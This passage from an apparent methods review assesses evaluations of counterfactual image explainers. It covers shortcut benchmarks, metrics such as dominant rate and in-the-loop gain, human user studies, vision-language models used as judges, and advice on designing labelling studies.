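Bender and colleagues compared ACE, DiME, the related FastDiME, and their own explainer, SCE, on three datasets with planted shortcuts. The datasets were Square, the CelebA photographs with an added copyright tag, and the selection of Camelyon17 tissue images in which the diagnosis can be inferred from the hospital.

They introduced two measures that require a known answer. The dominant rate compares how often the explainer changes the classifier's dominant feature with how often that feature actually dominates:

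$$\text{dominant rate}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}}{R_{\text{true}}}$$

R_true is the rate at which the dominant feature, such as the large background in Square, outweighs the competing feature. R_actual is the rate at which the dominant feature changes in the counterfactual images. The dominant rate is R_actual divided by R_true. If the background dominates in 90% of cases but the explainer changes it in only 45%, the dominant rate is 50%. Bender and colleagues treat higher values as better, but the ideal is 100%, because above that the explainer changes the feature more often than the classifier's behaviour justifies.

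In-the-loop gain measures whether the explanations help to repair the classifier. A program plays the part of a user who knows the true features of every image. It receives the counterfactual images and proposes corrections to the training data. For example, it could add a face that has gained a tag but no smile, labelled "not smiling". The researchers then retrain the classifier and test it on images without the planted correlation:

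$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy after}-\text{accuracy before}}{\text{error before}}$$

If accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, the error falls from 40% to 10%, and the gain is 0.30/0.40 = 75%. A gain of 0 means the explanations did not help, and a negative gain means retraining made the classifier worse.

The results below are for ResNet-18 classifiers. The non-adversarial rate is the share of successful counterfactual images that also flip the prediction of a distilled copy of the classifier.

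| Dataset and explainer | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, ACE | 3.4% | 100% | 36.7% | 0.0% |
| Square, DiME | 31.9% | 28.4% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| Square, FastDiME | 24.0% | 36.7% | 7.4% | −3.3% |
| Square, SCE | 100% | 96.1% | 103.9% | 93.4% |
| Copyright tag, ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% |
| Copyright tag, DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 74.7% | 3.0% |
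| Copyright tag, FastDiME | 57.5% | 14.8% | 86.6% | 8.3% |
| Copyright tag, SCE | 94.0% | 100% | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Camelyon17, ACE | 56.5% | 29.2% | 12.8% | 7.0% |
| Camelyon17, DiME | 93.0% | 44.6% | 2.1% | −3.8% |
| Camelyon17, FastDiME | 77.5% | 60.0% | 64.5% | 16.3% |
| Camelyon17, SCE | 53.0% | 100% | 64.8% | 22.0% |

SCE had the largest gain on every dataset. On Square, retraining the classifier with SCE's images eliminated more than nine tenths of its errors. On Camelyon17, SCE's lead over FastDiME was much smaller, and the retrained classifier still made 78% of its original errors.

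The dominant rate is a poor guide to the gain. On the tagged faces, FastDiME had the highest dominant rate but a gain of only 8.3%, probably because most of its changes were adversarial. When Bender and colleagues repeated this test with a vision transformer, a different kind of network, ACE and SCE both had a dominant rate of 100%, but ACE's gain was 16.0% and SCE's was 30.9%. DiME had a dominant rate of 87.5% and a gain of −0.4%.

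An explainer can flip many predictions without giving useful explanations. On Camelyon17, DiME flipped 93% of the classifier's predictions but almost never did so by changing the dominant feature, and retraining the classifier with DiME's images made it slightly worse.

Bender and colleagues deliberately made Square especially hard for explainers that favour small edits. Changing the background means changing most of the image, but ACE and FastDiME both penalise changed pixels and restore parts of the original. These restrictions can't fully explain their poor results, since DiME has no such restrictions and never made the required background change either. SCE has the same kind of restrictions as ACE and still succeeded, but it hardly ever did so without its smoothing step, so smoothing seems to have allowed it to change the background.

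Bender and colleagues also tested SCE without its mechanism for producing different explanations of the same image. Its diversity score fell from 95.5% to 7.4%, but the gain fell only from 93.4% to 89.9%. Diversity evidently mattered little in repairing this classifier, which relied mainly on one shortcut, but it would probably matter more for a classifier with several.

Bender and colleagues describe the gain as an exactly reproducible simulation of a user study. It measures something practical and isn't affected by what users expect to see. But the simulated user knows the true features in advance, so it benefits from changes that a person might not notice or understand. The gain also depends on a procedure that Bender and others had developed earlier for correcting and retraining the classifier, so an explainer suited to a different procedure could score poorly.

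### Leaving out the failures

The non-adversarial rate covers only successful counterfactual images, so it ranks ACE above SCE on Square. Yet out of 1,000 query images, ACE would flip the predictions of both the classifier and its copy for only 34, compared with 961 for SCE. ACE's gain was also zero.

ACE's high sparsity score on Square has the same weakness. The few images that an explainer flips may well be the easiest ones, such as those already close to the decision boundary, where a tiny change is enough. Good scores on these images are weak evidence about the others, and they can't be compared directly with the scores of an explainer that succeeded on harder images.

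The non-adversarial flip rate, which Bender, Kunz and colleagues added in 2026, avoids the problem by also counting failed flips against the explainer. Multiplying the flip rate by the non-adversarial rate gives this measure for all three datasets.

| Explainer | Square | Copyright tag | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4% | 19.0% | 16.5% |
| DiME | 9.1% | 11.0% | 41.5% |
| FastDiME | 8.8% | 8.5% | 46.5% |
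| SCE | 96.1% | 94.0% | 53.0% |

On Camelyon17, SCE's non-adversarial rate was 100% and FastDiME's was 60%, but SCE failed on almost half the images. When failed attempts are included, SCE's lead shrinks from 40 percentage points to less than seven, which fits better with the modest difference in their gains.

The same omission affects the FakeMNIST results. The gradient explainer's oracle score of 88.3% excludes the 31.9% of images for which it failed to change the prediction. The prediction changed and matched the oracle's for only about 60% of all images.

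Another solution is to compare explainers only on the query images that all of them flipped. This makes the comparison fairer, but on Square it would cover at most 3.4% of the images. It also leaves out the failures, so an evaluator would still need to report the flip rates next to the scores.

### Checking what should stay the same

When researchers know every factor in an image, they can also measure unwanted changes directly. Ha and Bender (2025) did this in *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* for models that predict a number instead of a class. In their version of the squares, each image has a small red square on a background anywhere from black to white, and the model predicts how bright the red is. The explainer has to change the square to a chosen brightness without affecting the background.

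They compared two explainers of their own. One adapts ACE and edits pixels, while the other edits a compressed code from which a diffusion model redraws the image. The pixel method had a smaller average error in the square's colour (0.13 versus 0.167) and changed the background less (0.012 versus 0.032). In one example, the code method also moved the square slightly. Neither colour error measures movement, so even in an image this simple, an evaluator who doesn't measure every factor can miss a change.

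The ranking on squares did not fully carry over to photographs. When Ha and Bender applied both methods to a model that estimates people's ages, the pixel method again kept the rest of the face closer to the original. But an independently trained model's outputs were closer to the explained model's on the code method's images (an average difference of 0.184, compared with 0.260 for the pixel method). The code method could change the shape of a face as well as its texture, and shape matters for age but not for the brightness of a square.

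Handwriting is a middle ground between squares and faces. Morpho-MNIST is a version of the MNIST handwritten digits that comes with software for measuring properties such as thickness and slant. Taylor-Melanson and colleagues point out that researchers can also use the software to change these properties, and so build chosen relationships between them into the data.

Cao and colleagues used only the measurements. Their explainer, LeapFactual, should change which digit an image shows while preserving the handwriting style. They compared its standard and reliable versions with a search through a generative model's latent space and with a generative model that takes the target digit as an input. The classifier being explained was 96.6% accurate. The table shows the share of images assigned to the target digit and the average relative error in each property, where lower is better.

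| Measure | Latent search | Conditional generator | LeapFactual, standard | LeapFactual, reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target digit reached | 82.8% | 94.2% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Area | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Length of strokes | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Slant | 4.37 | 3.46 | 2.50 | 3.31 |
| Thickness | 0.172 | 0.086 | 0.081 | 0.090 |
| Width | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| Height | 0.062 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.030 |

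The standard version of LeapFactual had the smallest error on all six properties. The reliable version reached the target digit slightly more often, but its errors were larger than the standard version's on every property and slightly larger than the conditional generator's on thickness and height. Cao and colleagues nevertheless write that it reached the target more often without compromising similarity.

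Results on Morpho-MNIST are less conclusive than those on FakeMNIST because some of these properties should change with the digit. An 8 normally has longer strokes than a 1, so an explainer that turns a 1 into an 8 should lengthen the strokes. The ideal error for length or area is therefore not zero, and its value is unknown. Thickness is a better test because the same pen could have written either digit. Three of the four methods are within 0.01 of each other on thickness.

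The large relative errors for slant mean little, because relative error divides the change by the original value and many digits have a slant close to zero. If a digit's slant goes from 1 degree to 4 degrees, the relative error is 3, though a reader would hardly notice the change. Reporting the change in degrees would be more informative.

Cao and colleagues also compared each counterfactual image with the generative model's reconstruction of the query image, rather than with the query image itself. This isolates the effect of the explainer but leaves out any distortion from the reconstruction. A user who compares the counterfactual image with the query image would see both the explainer's changes and that distortion.

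Sometimes the right answer is so obvious that the factors hardly need to be measured. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (Vaeth, Fruehwald and colleagues, 2024) introduces SportBalls, a dataset in which each image shows three balls of various kinds on a white background. A classifier detects whether an image contains a soccer ball, with 96.8% accuracy. To change its answer from yes to no, an explainer should remove every soccer ball and leave the other balls where they are.

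In the examples Vaeth and colleagues show, their diffusion-based explainer removed the soccer balls, even when another ball partly covered one. A plain gradient attack also flipped the classifier's decision but did not visibly change the balls. When they dropped the requirement to stay close to the query image, the explainer removed the soccer balls but did not preserve the original arrangement.

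SportBalls also exposed a weakness in one of their own measures, which estimates how plausible an image is from how much more information a generative model needs to encode it than to encode the query image. On faces, this measure clearly separated the explainer (−0.4 bits per pixel value) from the attack (+1.1). On SportBalls, the averages were +0.3 and +0.4, a negligible difference given how much the explainer's score varied, even though anyone could see which images still had a soccer ball. The test used only four starting images with sixteen results each, so it is more a demonstration than a benchmark.

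### Where a known answer can mislead

The factors that designers choose may differ from the ones that matter in real photographs. A copyright tag always looks similar and stays in one corner, whereas a real shortcut might be a combination of lighting, camera angle and background. An explainer that finds the tag may still miss a less distinct shortcut. Camelyon17 is closer to a real shortcut, because the hospital affects the whole image in ways that nobody specified. SCE's gain was smallest on this dataset.

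Another risk is that the classifier does not use the planted factor. In SynthDerm, the four real signs fully determine the label, so a classifier could be perfectly accurate without using surgical markings. An explainer that never drew markings would then be right, but an evaluator who assumed the classifier used them would count this as a failure. Since a program draws the lesions, the evaluator can check whether the classifier uses markings by drawing each lesion with and without them and comparing the classifier's outputs.

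A similar check is possible on real photographs. Ha and Bender noticed that their explainer often added glasses to raise the age model's estimates for young people. They used an image editor to put glasses on people in other photographs, and the estimated age rose by seven years on average and by eleven in one case. Because the editor worked independently of the explainer, this is good evidence that the model responds to glasses. A feature can therefore become a known answer after an explainer suggests it, but this method can't reveal shortcuts that the explainer missed.

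The people who ran the main comparisons also designed the explainers that won them. This is true of the generative explainer on FakeMNIST, DISSECT on 3D Shapes and SynthDerm, SCE on Square and the tagged faces, and LeapFactual on Morpho-MNIST. This matters even if the designers did nothing improper, because they naturally build datasets around the problem their method solves and know best how to adjust its settings. For example, DISSECT finds several features at once, and its designers tested it on classifiers with several features. On Morpho-MNIST, Cao and colleagues built the competing methods themselves as general examples of two approaches, so a well-tuned published explainer might have done better.

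Testing other people's explainers can also be difficult. Vaeth and colleagues wanted to compare their method with earlier diffusion-based ones but could not reproduce the original results. It would be fairer if someone without an explainer of their own generated the images, chose the label rule and trained the classifier. The designers of each explainer could then submit their counterfactual images before learning which factors the classifier uses.

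## Asking people, and asking models in their place

Researchers who plant a shortcut can measure which factors an explainer changes, but not whether a person looking at the images would notice the changes. To find that out, they have to ask people, and the results depend on which question they ask.

In Delzer and Bender's watermark example, a face keeps its level mouth while a watermark becomes more opaque, and the classifier switches to "smiling". If an evaluator asks viewers what the image shows, they will describe a person who isn't smiling, which counts against the explainer. If asked whether the explanation is satisfying, many will probably say no, because a watermark has nothing to do with smiling. But if asked what the classifier relies on, they can correctly answer "the watermark".

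Asking people which class an image shows tests whether the change is representative of that class in the world. Asking how satisfied they are with an explanation records their impression of it. Only asking what the classifier relies on tests whether they have understood the classifier. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) criticise studies in which participants only had to recognise a property such as smiling, because a correct answer does not show that they understand the model. They also considered asking people to predict the classifier's output, but participants in earlier work had found this very hard. Asking whether a classifier was fit for use worked no better, because people in their pilot studies approved classifiers they knew to be biased.

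Some studies test whether people learn to recognize the classes. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) used counterfactual explanations to teach participants to tell bird species apart. The researchers chose images on which their explainer scored much better than the explainers it was compared with on an automatic measure of consistency. The experiment can therefore show that a large difference in that measure matters to learners, but not how often such a difference occurs.

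### A study with abstract animals

Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt (2021), in *Two4Two*, describe a program that draws two kinds of abstract animal for such studies. They avoided photographs because participants use their own knowledge to interpret them. In an earlier study, for example, some people started reasoning about horse-riding equipment.

Each animal has a spine of four blocks and four more blocks for legs. One pair of legs is always extended, while the other points inwards on a "Peeky" and outwards on a "Stretchy". The program can separately set the animal's colour, the shape of its blocks, its posture and the background colour. In a first test with 30 people, 83% recognised that a classifier used the position of the limbs, but only 43% found a planted colour bias and 47% a planted rotation bias.

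Sixt and colleagues then used the program to compare explanations. They made colour predict the class only when the legs were near the middle, where they hardly distinguished the animals. They also gave most clear Peekies cubic blocks and most clear Stretchies round ones. Their classifier was 96.7% accurate. They changed one factor at a time to find out what it relied on. Moving the legs flipped 41.7% of predictions, while changing the colour flipped 7.1%, the block shape 3.9% and the background 2.6%.

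They counted the legs, colour and block shape as relevant, and the background and posture as irrelevant. But a participant who called posture relevant was not obviously wrong, since bending the animal flipped 3.6% of predictions, almost as many as changing the block shape. Changing the block shape did tend to push the classifier's score in a consistent direction, whereas bending did not.

For the main study, Sixt and colleagues divided 240 people at random into three groups. The baseline group saw 50 ordinary images in five columns, sorted by the classifier's score from "very certain" for one animal to "very certain" for the other. The second group saw the same number of images, but each row showed counterfactual versions of a single animal. The classifier was an invertible network φ, which turns an image x into features and can turn features back into an image. It scores the features with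 a list of weights w, so the counterfactual image is

$$\tilde{x}=\varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(x)+\alpha w\big)$$

where a larger α moves the score further. The third group saw "concepts", patterns that an algorithm had found inside the network, as highlighted regions on example images.

Participants watched three short videos, took a comprehension test, and then said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the system. They earned £0.40 for each correct answer. The table shows the share of correct answers.

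| Attribute | Correct answer | Baseline | Counterfactual images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | relevant | 85.9% | 100% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour | relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background | irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture | irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Overall, the counterfactual images were not significantly better than the baseline's sorted images (P = 0.441). They helped people find the colour bias, which more than 40% of the baseline group missed, but they also led more people to wrongly suspect the background. This trade-off may be worthwhile for someone auditing a classifier, because they can easily check a false suspicion by changing the background and watching the output, but they won't check for a shortcut they don't suspect. Sixt and colleagues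 did not plan the single-attribute comparisons in advance, but they did correct them for the number of tests.

The false suspicions came from very small changes. A separate network, trained to measure the attributes, measured an average background change of only 0.045 over a counterfactual series, compared with 0.440 for colour and 0.624 for block shape. Of the 21 participants who reported seeing the background change, 12 concluded that it mattered. Block shape also changed more than colour, although the classifier relied more on colour, so viewers can't safely infer an attribute's importance from how much it changes.

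Written answers showed that many participants expected every image to fit a rule, and rejected colour because they had seen both blue Peekies and blue Stretchies. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. An explainer can't do much about that, but it might help if the instructions explained that a colour can be more common in one class without appearing in every image.

Two annotators read the written answers and removed participants who had copied and pasted text or seriously misunderstood the task. They removed 18 of the 80 people in the counterfactual group but only 9 from the baseline group. If the people they removed would also have scored worst, the exclusions make the counterfactual images look slightly better than they should. The study also covers only one classifier and one counterfactual method, and its animals are much simpler than faces. Sixt and colleagues estimate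 that comparing one method with the baseline costs £1,400, so repeating the study for another explainer would be affordable.

### Whether satisfaction follows the automatic scores

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared people's ratings with seven automatic scores. Their 167 participants each rated 12 explanations, giving 2,004 sets of ratings for 85 counterfactuals. The data were tables, not images, and all the counterfactuals came from one explainer, the prototype method by Van Looveren and Klaise. The three datasets covered mushrooms, obesity and heart disease. An explanation might show, for example, which properties of a poisonous mushroom would have to differ for the classifier to call it edible.

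Liedeker and colleagues asked participants whether the predicted class was accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying. The five ratings mostly rose and fell together, and a single factor accounted for 74% of their variation. People seem to have answered all five questions from one general impression, so asking about plausibility separately added little. The researchers averaged the ratings into one quality score.

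Across all 85 explanations, the trust score was the only automatic score that correlated significantly with this average (r = 0.31). It compares a counterfactual's distance to training examples of its predicted class with its distance to those of the nearest other class. The other six scores had correlations between −0.1 and 0.1. One of them is an oracle score, calculated here as the product of the probabilities that two separately trained classifiers give the target class.

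The correlations also varied by subject. For mushrooms, several scores, including the number and size of the changes, correlated with some of the ratings at −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, the significant correlations were mostly positive, at 0.37 to 0.52, and involved other scores, such as the share of important features that had changed. For heart disease, none was significant. Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. But on the scale they describe, 1 means "definitely yes" and 4 means "definitely no", and they do not mention reversing it. If they didn't reverse it, the preferences run the other way, though the correlations are just as strong.

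Combining the scores did not reliably help predict the ratings. Liedeker and colleagues tried all 127 combinations with five kinds of prediction model. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average rating, and negative for worse ones. The best kind of model, a random forest, averaged −0.47. It did better at predicting satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, reaching 0.33 with three scores, but adding more scores made those predictions worse.

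The small samples may explain part of this failure. With only 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, a model with seven inputs easily fits noise, and the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. Individual participants also agreed little with one another, which limits how well any score could match their ratings. The results are good evidence against substituting these scores for people's ratings, but not against a modest relationship between the two.

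A smaller study on tabular data supports the same conclusion. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot in which 20 participants preferred the closest counterfactual in only 63.8% of cases.

These correlations should not be assumed to hold for images, because Liedeker and colleagues highlighted the cells that had changed, whereas someone comparing two faces has to find the change first. The warning still applies, since image researchers use similar measures of distance, sparsity and agreement with an oracle, and have even less evidence that these measures match viewers' opinions. Higher satisfaction also would not show better understanding, because a person could be very satisfied with a picture of a smile that had nothing to do with the classifier's decision.

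### Where people and classifiers change their minds

*V-CECE* (Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) compares people with classifiers on photographs taken from cars, where the class is whether the driver should stop or move. Its explainer, also called V-CECE, lists the objects in a "stop" photograph and in a similar "move" photograph, then calculates which additions, removals and replacements would turn one list into the other with the least total change. A replacement counts as a smaller change if the two objects are close together in WordNet, a database of word meanings. An image generator then makes the edits one at a time until the classifier's prediction changes.

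In a survey, 31 people looked at the original photograph and the numbered sequence of edits. They marked the step at which they thought the class changed, or said it never did, and judged whether the image had serious visual flaws.

| Classifier | Edits until the classifier changed | Edits until people saw a change | Images without serious flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 | 59.7% |
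| ConvNext | 7.35 | 2.27 | 34.2% |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30.2% |
| Swin | 6.31 | 2.25 | 56.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 1.88 | 69.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.37 | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 4.33 | 2.69 | 70.0% |

The first four models are ordinary image classifiers. The Claude models, by Anthropic, are vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. In one photograph, removing the car in front was enough to change the classification for people and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but DenseNet needed six edits, which also removed a pavement and a building. Spanos and colleagues conclude that the Claude models classify these scenes by roughly the same objects as people do, while the ordinary classifiers do not.

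The study's design partly explains the gap. Each sequence stopped when the classifier's prediction changed, so participants could choose that step, an earlier one or none, but never a later one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also set the order of the edits in one version of the method and helped to place objects in every version, which may have favoured it and related models as classifiers. But these causes alone probably do not account for a gap of three edits for DenseNet, compared with less than one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gap matters to evaluators because a late change in prediction may result from accumulated damage to the image, in which case the last edit does not explain the change.

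The survey also gives a rare comparison of FID with people's judgement of counterfactual images. EfficientNet's images had a better FID (67 to 69) than those of the other three ordinary classifiers (82 to 99), yet participants found serious flaws in them most often. The comparison is imperfect because FID covered all the images and the survey only some, and the EfficientNet sequences in the survey were longer than average. Spanos and colleagues describe their survey as modest in size and did not measure how much participants agreed.

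### Vision-language models as judges

Some researchers use vision-language models in place of participants, since these models can answer questions about images. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* does this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model. GPT-4o receives a set of original faces, a set of counterfactual ones and the attribute that should change, and gives scores from 1 to 10 on validity, sparsity, proximity and realism. Validity here means that the target attribute appears convincingly, not that the classifier's prediction changed.

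The final score is the average of the four. The paper's own explainer, CECAS, came first on seven of eight tasks.

| Task | CECAS | ACE | DiME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile, CelebA | 8.24 | 8.14 | 7.49 |
| Smile, CelebA-HQ | 8.55 | 8.19 | 6.18 |
| Age, CelebA | 7.57 | 7.13 | 7.06 |
| Age, CelebA-HQ | 6.19 | 5.76 | 3.95 |
| Driving scenes | 7.77 | 7.86 | 4.07 |
| Sorrel horse to zebra | 6.37 | 5.73 | – |
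| Cougar to cheetah | 7.61 | 7.14 | – |
| Persian to Egyptian cat | 7.63 | 6.93 | – |

Averaging the criteria is a serious flaw, because an explainer that returned every photograph unchanged would deserve a 1 for validity and a 10 for each of the others. Its average of 7.75 would be higher than CECAS's score on five of the eight tasks. The prompt also includes the intended answer, so GPT-4o may report a faint smile because the prompt mentions one. None of the criteria measures what the classifier relies on, and the paper doesn't report any check of GPT-4o's scores against people's. The evidence is therefore much too weak to support the paper's conclusion that the high scores show the greatest interpretability.

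Other researchers have made such checks, though not on explainers' counterfactual images. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (2026) compares two newer judges with people on 1,000 generated images. It measures agreement with κ, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.71 and Qwen3-VL 0.76, but agreement fell to between 0.58 and 0.70 on images of counterfactual situations. If judges do worse on scenes that depart from what normally happens, they could also do worse on edited images.

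*DifFRACT* (2026), a study of the inner workings of image generators, shows that replacing human annotators with a model can change a conclusion even when the model agrees well with people. In four of five experiments with three annotators, a Qwen model agreed with each annotator about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. On another task, the model labeled a reflection as removed by an edit in only 16 of 85 images, while the human annotator did so in 44. With the model's labels, one difference between conditions shrank from 7.9 to 2.5 percentage points and was no longer significant.

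Agreement between model judges and people also depends on what they are assessing. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026), three researchers checked a model judge's scores for 192 written explanations of image classifications. The judge's rank correlation with people was 0.73 for whether an explanation was easy to understand, but only 0.38 for whether every claim was visible in the image and 0.23 for whether the explanation counted things correctly. Judging a counterfactual image requires similarly close inspection, for example to notice that an earring has disappeared.

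A different judge may also produce a different result. In *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (2025), changing the language model that extracted concepts and judged the answers affected the scores far more than changing the program that edited the images. Evaluators comparing explainers should therefore use the same judge for all of them and repeat the comparison with a second judge.

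### Designing a labelling study

Asking people what class an image shows is cheap enough that most evaluations could include it. Suppose an evaluator wants to compare three explainers on 200 unsmiling faces. People would label the 600 counterfactual images, the 200 unchanged faces and 200 real photographs of other people smiling. Collecting three labels for each of these 1,000 images, at ten seconds per label, would take about eight hours in total and cost roughly £95 at the hourly rate that Sixt and colleagues paid.

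Raters should see one image at a time and answer "smiling", "not smiling" or "can't tell", without knowing the target class or which explainer made the image. All images should have the same size and file format, since a difference in sharpness could reveal the explainer. Nobody should see two versions of the same face, because a rater who recognises it will look for the difference. Twelve raters are enough. Each labels one version of each of the 200 faces and 50 of the real smiles, which takes about 42 minutes.

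The real smiles and the unchanged faces are controls for interpreting the raters' labels. Suppose raters see a smile in 94% of the real smiles, 6% of the unchanged faces and 72% of one explainer's images. The explainer has then covered (72 − 6)/(94 − 6), or 75%, of the distance between the two controls. Without the controls, we couldn't tell whether raters saw no smile in the other 28% of the explainer's images because the images were poor or because the raters were strict about what counts as a smile. Researchers could also pass half of the unchanged faces through the explainer's generator to test whether the artifacts it leaves are enough to affect the answers.

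Failed images must stay in the total. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026), which concerns edits made on request and not explanations of a classifier, gives a good model for this. Two readers who did not know which method had made each X-ray judged whether the requested change was present, whether anything else had changed, and whether the image had flaws. The share of successes is

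$$\text{target completion}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}U_iT_i$$

where N is the number of requests, U_i is 1 if request i produced a usable image, and T_i is 1 if that image shows the requested change. If a method fails to produce 40 of 200 images and 120 of the rest succeed, it scores 60%, not 75%. The paper reports unintended changes separately, so a method can't make up for them with realism.

Labels alone do not show whether people can tell what changed. To test this, a different group of raters should see the query and counterfactual images side by side, in random order, and write down what differs before they see any list of attributes. Some pairs should contain no intended change, to show how often people report differences that aren't there. Someone who doesn't know which explainer produced each pair can then count how many raters named the same change.

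Evaluators should report agreement between raters as κ as well as a percentage:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here p_o is the share of images on which two raters agree and p_e is the share expected by chance. If both raters say "smiling" for 90% of the images and agree on 90%, chance would produce 82% agreement, and κ is only 0.44. If each says "smiling" for half the images, the same 90% agreement gives a κ of 0.80. It helps to calculate agreement separately for the controls and for each explainer. If raters agree about real smiles but not about one explainer's images, the disagreement probably comes from ambiguous images rather than from the raters.

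Finding out what people learn about the classifier takes a larger study, with a classifier whose shortcuts are known, a control group that sees only ordinary images sorted by the classifier's score, and rules for excluding participants set before the study starts. Bender, Kunz and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the work when an explainer edits images along a fixed set of directions, such as "more railway track". For each direction, a person looks at a collage of before-and-after pairs and decides once whether the collage shows real evidence for the class, a shortcut or unrealistic images. With 10 directions, 5 classifiers and 100 images for each combination, this takes 10 decisions instead of 5,000.

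They also used such a decision to retrain a classifier of freight and passenger railway cars. A person marked a view along the tracks as a shortcut, and retraining raised accuracy, averaged over images with and without the tracks, from 96.4% to 97.2%. That person was the paper's first author, so the result doesn't show that an outsider would have read the collage the same way.

A vision-language model can extend a labelling study to thousands of images if, like the raters, it sees the images one at a time, including the controls, and answers the same neutral question. Studies should report its agreement with people separately for each explainer, because an average across explainers can hide a bias that affects the ranking. If the model labels 90% of one explainer's faint smiles "smiling" when people label only 60% that way, but matches people on the other explainers, it will favour that explainer,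 and labelling more images will not correct the bias.
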